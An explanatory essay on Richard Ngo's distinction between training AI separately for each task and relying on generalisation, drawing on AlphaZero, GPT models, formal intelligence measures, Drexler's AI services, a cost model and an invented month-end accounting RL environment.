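# Task-based and generalisation-based approaches to AI that can do many economically important tasks

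## The two approaches and where the distinction comes from

The task-based and generalisation-based approaches are two ways of building AI systems that can do many economically important tasks. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for every task they want it to do. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on some tasks and rely on it to do others with little or no practice, by reusing what it learned. The names come from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, in a section on superintelligence published on 28 September 2020.

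Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the report to make the best case he could that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might threaten humanity's existence. AGI means AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks. Ngo rested the case on four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and humanity will therefore lose control of its future. The distinction between the two approaches concerns how a machine becomes good at many things, so it belongs to the first premise. A reader can find the distinction useful and still reject the other three premises.

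### Tasks, training and transfer

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable goal, such as winning a game of Go or closing a month's accounts. A role is a job made of many tasks that share one context, such as chief executive. Machine-learning researchers often use "task" a little more formally, to mean an environment together with a rule that assigns rewards. In a later comment on his report, Ngo pointed out that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, use such a rule to build the goal into the environment.

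Nearly all the systems discussed below are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, makes a good small example. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of how the game will end. The parameters start at random values. The program plays against itself, and the rules of the game settle each result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent then shifts the parameters a little in whatever direction lowers this quantity,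 the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term shrinks as the estimates improve. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, come to match π, the probabilities produced by a look-ahead search of possible continuations. The last term discourages large parameter values, where θ stands for all the parameters and c sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is the same for chess and Go, and whether a network learns to play one or the other depends on the games it is trained on.

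This kind of training is reinforcement learning (RL), or learning by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. OpenAI Five, for example, was an RL system for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that at each step the system received about 16,000 values describing the state of the game and chose among thousands of possible actions, such as a movement or an attack. Each full game, called an episode, lasted roughly 20,000 steps. The system received reward for winning and for intermediate events such as collecting resources. The developers wrote the reward rule at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game. An RL environment consists of a simulated starting state, a set of permitted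 actions, and a grader that gives the reward.

Language models begin differently, with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a very large body of text. Given "The capital of France is", training shifts the parameters so that "Paris" becomes a more probable continuation. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, such as film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and developers had to collect a new set for every task.

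Generalisation is good performance on cases that were absent from training. It can be modest, as when a chess network correctly evaluates a position that never came up in its practice games, or it can extend to a different kind of task. Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2026) sets the exercise of testing whether a program that has learned Othello on a four-by-four board learns the six-by-six game any faster. Transfer is positive if it does, zero if the earlier training makes no difference, and negative if the earlier training slows learning.

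### Ngo's definitions

In the task-based approach, an agent does well at many tasks because its developers optimised it specifically for each one. In the generalisation-based approach, an agent can work out how to do new tasks with little or no training on them by generalising from previous experience.

The two approaches differ in how a system becomes competent at its tasks, not in how many tasks it can do. A system that handles three hundred tasks is still task-based if its developers trained it for all of them. Performance alone may not reveal how the system gained its competence. The phrase "little or no" also allows for degrees, and Ngo regards the approaches as the ends of a spectrum.

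In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), two years after his report, Ngo partly explained why the source of a system's competence matters even if either approach gets the work done. He said that people describe generality in several ways: coping with many environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, or acting coherently over weeks and months. He thought these abilities were connected. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb, stored in its weights. When situations vary widely, data is scarce, or the work takes a long time, those rules are no longer enough and the system has to "get more out of less". The 2020 report applies similar reasoning to jobs. Ngo expected task-specific training to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, but doubted that it would be the first method to produce a competent chief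 executive.

### Electricity, GPT and human childhood

Ngo illustrates the task-based approach with electricity, which is a powerful and general technology, but people still have to design a particular way of applying it to each use. Similarly, computers before machine learning could process any input, but somebody had to write detailed instructions for each program. AlphaZero fits the comparison closely, because Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three of their games but trained a separate copy to play each one.

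The analogy leaves open how much each new application costs. If fitting a general method to a new task is as cheap as wiring a lamp, developers could cover a great many tasks one after another. The engineer Eric Drexler expects something like this of the bounded systems he calls AI services. If every application costs as much as OpenAI Five did, developers could cover far fewer tasks.

Ngo's examples of the generalisation-based approach were GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from OpenAI. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 only to predict text, using about eight million web documents. They collected the pages from links that Reddit users had shared and other users had rated well. They hoped that such text would already contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, an English news story may quote a politician in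 French and then give the meaning in English, and a model has to learn a little translation to get better at predicting such passages. The researchers tested what GPT-2 had learned by giving it tasks only through its input text. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue.

Ngo wrote that GPT-2 reached state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks without fine-tuning. That is too generous to GPT-2. The record-setting results that Radford and colleagues headline, on seven datasets out of eight, were in language modelling, which is the task the model had trained on, applied to unfamiliar collections of text. On tasks further away the picture was mixed:

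| Task | GPT-2 without fine-tuning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 55 | 89 for humans; GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on over 127,000 examples |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |
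| News summaries (ROUGE, a measure of overlap with human summaries) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, called these abilities "rudimentary". That seems right, but the results still support the point Ngo's argument needed. The researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than earlier work on this kind of translation had used. The model's ability to translate from French at all is therefore evidence of transfer. Its summaries are also evidence, because they scored 6.4 points lower without the "TL;DR:" cue, which means that a few characters of text were enough to trigger task-specific behaviour.

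GPT-3 is a better example than GPT-2. Brown and colleagues made it more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters, and again did no fine-tuning. They tested it with an instruction alone, with one worked example in the prompt, and with as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. Learning a task from the prompt while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score equalled or beat those of the best systems fine-tuned for TriviaQA. GPT-3 still did badly on some other tests, including one that asked whether one sentence follows from another.

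Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one that appeared, in some form, during pretraining. The answer affects the distinction between the two approaches. If the pretraining text already contains thousands of worked examples of a task, then the model has been trained on that task, even though nobody planned it.

Ngo's remaining example is humans. Evolution "trained" them to learn quickly, perceive, move and deal with other people. In childhood, people then learn language and acquire a detailed knowledge of modern society. Hardly any of this training involves the tasks that adults do for a living, so adults can do those tasks only by reusing what they have already learned. Ngo particularly emphasised abstraction, the ability to extract the structure that different situations share, because it saves people from having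 to learn about each situation separately. They can then pass on what they learn by communicating with others.

Adults do get task-specific training, often for years, but even a surgeon learns from a tiny number of operations compared with the number of games a game-playing program trains on, so the comparison still holds. A more serious difficulty is that the human case shows that general skills can arise from training on other tasks, but not which tasks or how much training this takes. Perhaps some particular feature of the ancestral environment was necessary, such as a social "arms race" in which people had to keep outwitting one another. Ngo replied that developers could recreate most such features in artificial environments. That is a reasonable argument that AI could acquire general skills this way, but it doesn't explain how to train them.

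### AI in 2020

When Ngo wrote, the best-known achievements of reinforcement learning were agents that each played a single game. He named StarCraft, Dota and Go, and observed that the algorithms of the time produced agents that performed well only on specific tasks they had a lot of experience with. Plaat likewise described the subject of his textbook, whose preface dates from April 2020, as single games and "narrow intelligence".

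According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in about nine hours to master chess. None of that practice contributed to its training in Go. OpenAI Five trained for ten months on Dota 2 alone. It beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Both results came from a version of the game that offered 17 of the usual 117 characters.

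Even changes within the same game were a problem. The publisher of Dota 2 kept releasing new versions, the developers kept changing their own system, and retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive. Berner and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called "surgery", which carried the trained parameters over into an altered network, and used it more than twenty times. This was a useful kind of transfer, but only from one version of Dota 2 to the next.

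In 2020, game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning and language models trained on text were largely separate, so Ngo could take his example of each approach from a different line of work. Developers have since combined the two.

### How developers train a leading model in 2026

A leading system in 2026 is typically a single model trained in two broad stages. Developers first pretrain it on text, much as OpenAI did with GPT-3. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained to be useful. They then post-train it, adjusting the same weights further, largely through reinforcement learning.

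The vocabulary used for games also applies to this second stage, with small changes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) formally treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The prompt is the situation, and the entire response is the action. A grader gives the response a reward. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the developers sample responses, score them, and shift the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Current methods add refinements, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. One widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, was also used to train OpenAI Five.

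The reward can come from several sources. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) includes both preference rewards, based on which of two answers people prefer, and objectives based on a verifier, a procedure that checks the answer. A verifier can check answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and programming exercises with tests. Developers assemble many tasks of this kind and train one model on all of them.

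The largest difference from 2020 is the starting point. AlphaZero started from random parameters and the rules of one game, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network already trained on a very large amount of text. Some of the responses it samples are therefore sensible from the start, so there is something to reward.

The same model therefore combines both of Ngo's approaches. When developers include a task in post-training, they optimise the model specifically for that task, which is the task-based approach. For other tasks, the model has to generalise from pretraining and from the tasks it was trained on. If it closes a company's monthly accounts correctly, the accounts look the same whether developers trained it on bookkeeping or it generalised from other work.

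## How to tell the two approaches apart

Formal definitions of machine intelligence have the same problem as the bookkeeping example, because a system's performance is the easiest thing about it to measure.

### Adding up performance

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence for any machine at all, whatever its senses, goals or internal design. They model the machine as an agent that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment, as in reinforcement learning. Its universal intelligence is

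Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ. The total reward in any environment is capped at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The set E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. IQ tests implicitly do the same. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that continues with 58 fits the four numbers equally well.

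Legg and Hutter's formula gives narrow systems low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a high reward in one environment and very little in any other. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that records which rewards followed which actions. Nine times out of ten the program picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. It would play chess very badly, but it could exploit some regularity in almost every environment, so its Υ is higher than Deep Blue's.

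The formula has no term, however, for how an agent became competent, although it does favour fast learning during the test. One of Legg and Hutter's environments offers two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent each time it switches between them. Each reward is half the size of the one before, so an agent that misses the first three has lost seven-eighths of the total. An agent that already knows to alternate does best. Its Υ is the same whether a programmer wrote in the rule, the agent practised this game a million times beforehand, or it worked out the rule from experience of other games.

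Legg and Hutter accepted this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answered that if such a machine performed well in a huge range of environments, they would not mind how it did so. That position is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a machine can do now, but it doesn't help much with Ngo's distinction, because a table with a separate entry for every situation is the task-based approach at its most extreme. A further, practical problem is that no program can compute K exactly. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges this, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

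### Charging for knowledge and practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With enough recorded play, the program could master any video game, but storing more examples would not improve its ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

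Skill at chess can be good evidence of general ability in a human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that reached the same level in some other way.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks:

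I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ], where the inner sum runs over the curricula C

In this formula, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much the evaluator values solving it. A curriculum, C, is one course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The other three terms are fractions of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the fraction the system has before training. E, for experience, is the fraction it receives during training, counting only relevant information that is new to it. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction still missing when the initial system is combined with the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

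Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems start with 200 of those bits. System A receives another 300 from training and has to work out the remaining 500 itself, so GD / (P + E) is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. System B receives 700 from training and has to work out only 100, which gives 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.11. Both end up equally skilled, but A scores nine times higher. A system whose developers wrote in the whole solution has nothing left to work out and scores zero, however well it performs.

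Chollet counts a step as experience only if the learner is still learning from it. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps, he ignores any repetition after that, but he counts all 100 steps for a slow learner that is still picking things up at step 100. He also leaves out computing time, energy and the risks of practice, though he expects them to matter in some applications. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is partly a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

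Chollet's measure is closer to Ngo's distinction than Legg and Hutter's is, but it treats knowledge from earlier tasks differently. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that a system begins each task with only its priors, although he says the formalism could be extended to a lifetime of learning. Everything a language model learned in pretraining therefore counts as priors. If pretraining supplied 900 of the 1,000 bits needed for bookkeeping, the model would score about as badly as system B. Under Ngo's definition, the same model could be an excellent example of generalisation, as long as the 900 bits came from text about other things. Ngo's treatment seems more useful for predicting which jobs an AI could take on, because an employer has no reason to penalise a system for what it already knows.

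### Did AlphaZero do one task or two?

Ngo's distinction depends on identifying which task a system was trained for. This can be ambiguous, which is one reason he calls the approaches a spectrum. His example is AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself and then faced humans. The definitions allow us to say either that it did a single task, playing the game, or that it learned to beat copies of itself and then generalised to a second task, beating people.

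The matches that Silver and colleagues report were against other programs, but this hardly affects the puzzle. Their chess opponent, Stockfish, played very differently from AlphaZero. It searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, and relied on rules of thumb designed for chess. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. It also won convincingly in further matches that began from popular human openings, but it had discovered all of those openings itself and often played them in training, so the positions were not especially unfamiliar to it. "One task" seems the more natural description here.

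The other answer is more tempting for OpenAI Five. Chollet notes that it trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, yet within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. Practice against itself had prepared the system to beat the world champions and most of the public, but it would have needed more practice to beat those strategies.

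Chollet also offers a way to express how far apart two tasks are. It is the length of the shortest program that turns a solution of the first task into a solution of the second, divided by the length of the second solution:

H(S₂ | S₁) / H(S₂)

H is another symbol for Kolmogorov complexity. The ratio is near zero if a solution to the first task contains a solution to the second, and near one if it doesn't help. Nobody can compute the ratio exactly, but it shows why there is no natural line between one task and two. It is presumably near zero for playing against Stockfish after playing against oneself. It is higher for playing Go after shogi, since, as Plaat observes, a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

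A workable substitute is to measure how much extra practice a system needs before it does the second activity well. If it needs none, there is little point in calling the second activity a separate task, at least for that system.

Chollet names three regions of the spectrum. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new pictures. AlphaZero's games against Stockfish are another example. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, such as making coffee in any kitchen, including in situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and possibly some other species could do this.

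Ngo later gave a different reason to expect a continuum. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written debate with the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he disagreed with Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo thought that a system that memorises more and more patterns eventually has to understand them more abstractly and draw inferences between their parts. If he is right, training one network on enough separate tasks gradually turns into the generalisation-based approach, even if the developers don't intend it. Training a thousand separate networks would not have this effect, because none could learn from the others' data.

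### Whose effort counts

"Little or no training" also raises the question of whether developers' effort counts as task-specific, since they may work on a system for years before it sees a particular task and then for weeks more to adapt it. Buck Shlegeris, Adam Gleave and Matthew Graves pressed Ngo on this in a published exchange about his report. Ngo answered that what matters is the agent's own training on the task.

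By Ngo's criterion, AlphaZero is task-based, because each network had to learn its own game. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, the chess network needed about 20 million games, or four hours, to pass human level. If the criterion were developers' effort, AlphaZero would look like a general system, because Silver's team had little to redesign between games.

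Gleave distinguished two kinds of effort, human time and computing time. Moving AlphaZero from chess to shogi took little human time and a lot of computing. A language model that needs a carefully written prompt for each new job could be the reverse, since an engineer might spend three weeks on the wording while the model does no training. OpenAI Five took a lot of both, with ten months of training and repeated modifications by its developers.

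A method that uses enormous amounts of computing for each task but almost no human time could spread through the economy quickly, even though it is task-based by Ngo's criterion. Developers can run many computers at once and let them work overnight, whereas experts who understand both machine learning and, say, insurance claims are scarce. Forecasts of how soon AI will do a given job therefore have to account for both the computing and the human time required. Judging whether an agent can handle a task that nobody prepared it for requires looking at how it was trained.

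An engineer could study a set of images and write fixed rules for sorting similar ones. The resulting program does its task without any training, so a careless reader of Ngo's answer would conclude that it generalises. Ngo's full definition excludes the program, because a generalising agent has to draw on its own previous experience and this program has none. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developer. The program has plenty of system-centric generalisation, but the engineer is responsible for it.

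### When a general system pays for itself

A simple cost model shows what is at stake between the approaches. Suppose that training a separate system costs c per task, so that N tasks cost N × c. A general system costs G to build and then a further a to adapt to each task, for a total of G + N × a. The general system is cheaper once

N > G / (c − a)

Let c be $1 million, a $10,000 and G $1 billion. These numbers are invented, but they are convenient. Each task then saves $990,000, and the general system pays for itself at about 1,010 tasks. Other values, with G still at $1 billion, give quite different thresholds:

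| Separate training, per task (c) | Adapting the general system, per task (a) | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 1,010 |
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 2,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 10,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 11,111 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 |

Once adaptation is cheap, reducing its cost further has little effect. With c at $1 million, halving a from $10,000 to $5,000 lowers the threshold only from 1,010 tasks to 1,005. Reducing the cost of separate training has a much larger effect, as the last two rows show, and if c is no higher than a, the general system never pays for itself. The economic case for a general system therefore depends heavily on task-specific training remaining expensive, which a supporter of Drexler's AI services would dispute.

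The ratio a/c also gives a rough position on Ngo's spectrum. A value near zero means that the system needs almost nothing extra for a new task, a value of one means that its earlier learning saves nothing, and a value above one means negative transfer. The ratio in the first row of the table is 0.01. For the comparison to be fair, both methods have to reach the same standard of work. It also helps to calculate the ratio separately for human time and computing time, because a single figure in dollars hides the difference that Gleave pointed out.

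Costs vary between tasks. If training separately for task i costs cᵢ and adapting a general system to it costs aᵢ, the condition becomes Σ(cᵢ − aᵢ) > G, and a few very expensive tasks can outweigh hundreds of cheap ones. Where separate training is impossible, perhaps because nobody can simulate the work or repeat it often enough, c has no finite value, and a single valuable task might justify all of G. Once somebody has built a general system, G is a sunk cost. A firm with access to the system only has to compare a with c for the next task it cares about, so generalisation can be cheaper even for tasks that would never have justified building the system.

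### Hard cases

"The agent's own training" is best read as all the training that shaped its weights, including training done before they were copied. Suppose an AI trains for a long time on bookkeeping and then copies its weights to a successor. The successor's bookkeeping is task-based, even though it has never closed a set of accounts itself, and anything it can do beyond its predecessor's training is generalisation. If we took the phrase literally, the successor would count as a generaliser, but so would every fresh copy of AlphaZero installed on a new machine. Copying also matters for the cost model, where c and a are costs per task, not per copy. Copying a trained model is very cheap, as Ngo remarked in his interview with Filan, so a second bookkeeper is cheap, but we can't infer from this what a first tax adviser would cost.

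If inherited training counts, a descendant is task-based only at the tasks its ancestors practised. Ngo's example of humans as generalisation-based therefore still holds, because evolution did not train anyone's ancestors in accounting.

The two approaches are harder to tell apart when an AI is asked to do an unfamiliar job and responds by building a simulator, in which it trains a narrow AI to do the work. The narrow AI is task-based. The builder, if nobody trained it on this job, had to generalise to decide what to simulate and what to reward. Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from a skill program, which is the fixed program that the system produces for a task. He attributes intelligence to the process that produces skill programs. By that standard the builder is the general one, much as a human engineer is more general than the chess program she writes.

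If the builder and its narrow AIs are counted as one system, that system does need training on every task. It would use little human time and perhaps a great deal of computing. This system mixes the two approaches, and classifying it as either one would hide what matters about it, which is that it could take on new jobs without human help, but only jobs that it can simulate well enough for practice to be useful.

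A prompted language model is easier to classify in principle, because a few dozen worked examples in a prompt count as Ngo's "little or no" task-specific training. But, as with GPT-3, the pretraining text may already contain the task. Evaluators can search the text for close matches or, better, use tasks that people invented after the model was trained. Testing the model on a wider range of tasks doesn't help if the developers know them all in advance. Chollet criticises benchmarks that combine many tasks because developers can practise for each one, so the total score still measures a collection of skills.

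A model may train on one job, such as bookkeeping, and then move to another, such as preparing tax returns. It is task-based at bookkeeping. Whether it is also task-based at tax work depends on how much tax practice it needed. Suppose a new system would need 100,000 practice returns to reach a professional standard. If the bookkeeping model needs 2,000, its earlier learning has saved 98% of the practice, and it is close to the generalisation-based end. If it needs 95,000, it has barely generalised, even though the same network now does both jobs. Developers who then train it on the remaining returns make it more task-based at tax work, but the saving they measured beforehand is still evidence about its ability to generalise.

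An agent that keeps notes poses a different problem, because it can improve for months while its weights stay fixed. It might, for instance, write down how a client codes travel expenses and consult the note every month. This is still practice on the task, even though the result is stored in a file instead of in the weights. Legg and Hutter's simple agent also learned this way, from a table of past actions and rewards. So an agent that does the work well on its first day is relying on generalisation, while one that does it well only after fifty days of note-taking has had some task-specific training. Fifty days is still very little compared with 20 million games of chess, so it can still count as "little or no" training in Ngo's sense.

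If the agent records only its past answers, the log works like Chollet's table of stored situations and helps only when something similar comes up again. A note on why the client codes expenses as it does may help with cases the agent has not met, and perhaps with other clients. If the agent passes its notes to a new copy, they count as training for the copy, as inherited weights do, so testing whether the copy can generalise to this client's accounts requires removing the notes first.

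## Covering the economy one task at a time

The obvious weakness of the task-based approach is that somebody has to prepare a system for each of the enormous number of tasks in the economy. Supporters can reply that AI will eventually prepare these systems. Drexler (2019) makes this argument most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

### Drexler's AI services

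Drexler preferred to start from what AI systems do for people. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself until it surpasses humans at everything. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program, such as a self-driving car's planning software, which relies on a service that recognises objects in camera images.

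Drexler's model case is translation. The system takes in one text, puts out another, and then stops. Doing this well may take a lot of knowledge, since a good translation of a chemistry paper requires some chemistry. Drexler thought that translation systems could benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, and that their job would stay bounded however much knowledge they had. A service can therefore perform a narrow task while drawing on very broad knowledge.

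Drexler also separated the ability to learn from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she performs well. The two usually go together in humans, but Drexler imagines an expert who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems in her field, and we would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system, freeze it, and release a version that works without learning further. They can also pool the experience of many self-driving cars, train on it centrally, and send the improved software back to all of them.

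If learning can happen elsewhere, a system that does a job doesn't have to be able to learn a new one. Something else then has to produce the next system, and Drexler proposed automated AI research. He argued that if advances in AI gradually automate human tasks of every kind, they will also gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do, because those are human tasks too. By 2017, researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and better versions of gradient descent. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected the field to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought that even partial automation would speed up the rest.

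Developing new services then becomes a service too, carried out by AI systems. Suppose a port wants to catch mislabelled cargo. One system discusses the port's needs and asks for clarification, and another proposes designs. Others gather data, then train and test a model, while rival systems look for cases where the model fails. After release, a monitoring system collects the model's mistakes for the next upgrade. The port ends up with a stable program that inspects cargo declarations and does little else. The process runs again when another client brings a different problem.

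Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard the whole arrangement is generally intelligent, even if each program in it can do only its own job. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services" and expects the services to approach full coverage of human tasks but never quite reach it. In the earlier cost model, automated development keeps lowering the cost of training a separate system for each task, perhaps so far that a general system never pays for itself.

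This depends on the development system having something to train on and a way to tell whether the result works. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks it would have neither for most jobs. The internet contains a lot of writing about how to run a company or negotiate a deal, but few records of the steps people take when they do it. Programming is an exception because code is the work itself, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, holds a vast supply. Automated researchers in a data centre would have to practise other jobs on substitutes they had made themselves, and would get better at the substitutes but not necessarily at the jobs themselves. Reed notes that even in programming, maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.

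Reed expects the missing data to come from using AI in real businesses. Drexler could accept much of this, since the AI services he describes improve through use. Reed's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that automated research would cover the economy quickly. For example, the cargo inspector can't learn from its mistakes faster than the port discovers them, and the port may not discover a successful smuggler for years.

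### Ngo's objections and Drexler's revision

Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed with more of them than his later argument about chief executives might suggest. He was broadly sympathetic to the claim that services would replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed humans at nearly all of them. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do.

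Ngo was more doubtful that separate services could compete with a unified system once one was possible, because many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to an essay-writing service. He objected to Drexler's requirement that each module do a specific, known task, rather than to modules themselves. He argued that systems that learned their own internal divisions of labour were already outperforming ones that people had designed.

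Another objection is that humans use most of the same mental faculties in every job. If a thousand services all have to follow instructions, keep track of dates and notice when a number looks wrong, it is wasteful to train those abilities a thousand times. A unified system would be more efficient, especially if it could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Researchers use the term meta-learning for training on many tasks that makes a system faster at learning new ones. Ngo thought meta-learning was very important and didn't fit naturally into Drexler's model.

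He also pointed out that something has to combine the services to handle unfamiliar work, and that this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 about a month after Drexler's report appeared, and Drexler revisited the report once GPT-4 was available. He acknowledged having envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a single general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, and he now thought that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument. He still considered his services model a good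 description of AI in practice, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, and he said that general ability makes this specialisation easier.

That seems right as a description of how customers use AI, but it abandons much of the task-based approach. A firm can buy translation as a bounded service even though the model providing it learned to translate mostly from general text. Ngo's objection about shared faculties has held up well, since developers now train many of those faculties once, in pretraining. They take a task-based approach mainly in what they add afterwards.

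### Inside an accounting environment

Much of what they add comes from RL environments for particular jobs. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. One environment can support hundreds of tasks, each with its own prompt and grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, the task is to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

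An environment for closing a month's accounts would work in much the same way. The following one is invented. It runs in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that developers can copy and reset, and holds the records of a small cleaning company at the end of March. The starting files are the ledger, the bank statement, a folder of invoices, the company's emails and February's finished accounts. The ledger shows a profit of $31,600 for March and a bank balance of $84,405, but the balance on the bank statement is $83,410. The accountant who wrote the task has planted four problems:

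- The company paid $4,800 on 1 March for a year's insurance, and the ledger treats all of it as a March expense. Only $400 belongs to March.
- The electricity supplier hasn't sent its March bill yet, but one of its emails gives the amount as $2,150.
- Somebody entered a customer's payment of $960 twice.
- Nobody entered a bank charge of $35.

The prompt is to close the month's books and write the owner a short note about anything unusual. The model has tools to open files, search emails, run spreadsheet formulas and post entries to the ledger. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how one company, HUD, connects a model to such software. An intermediate program turns each of the model's commands into an action in the application and returns the result, and the system records every step.

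Correcting the insurance adds $4,400 to the profit, while the electricity and the bank charge subtract $2,185, so the correct profit is $33,815. The double payment doesn't affect profit, but removing it and entering the bank charge lowers the ledger's bank balance to $83,410, which matches the statement. When the model finishes, the grader checks the profit, the bank balance, the $4,400 of insurance carried forward, the $2,150 owed for electricity, and whether February's accounts are unchanged. A separate language model marks the note against criteria the accountant wrote. For simplicity, suppose the reward is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise.

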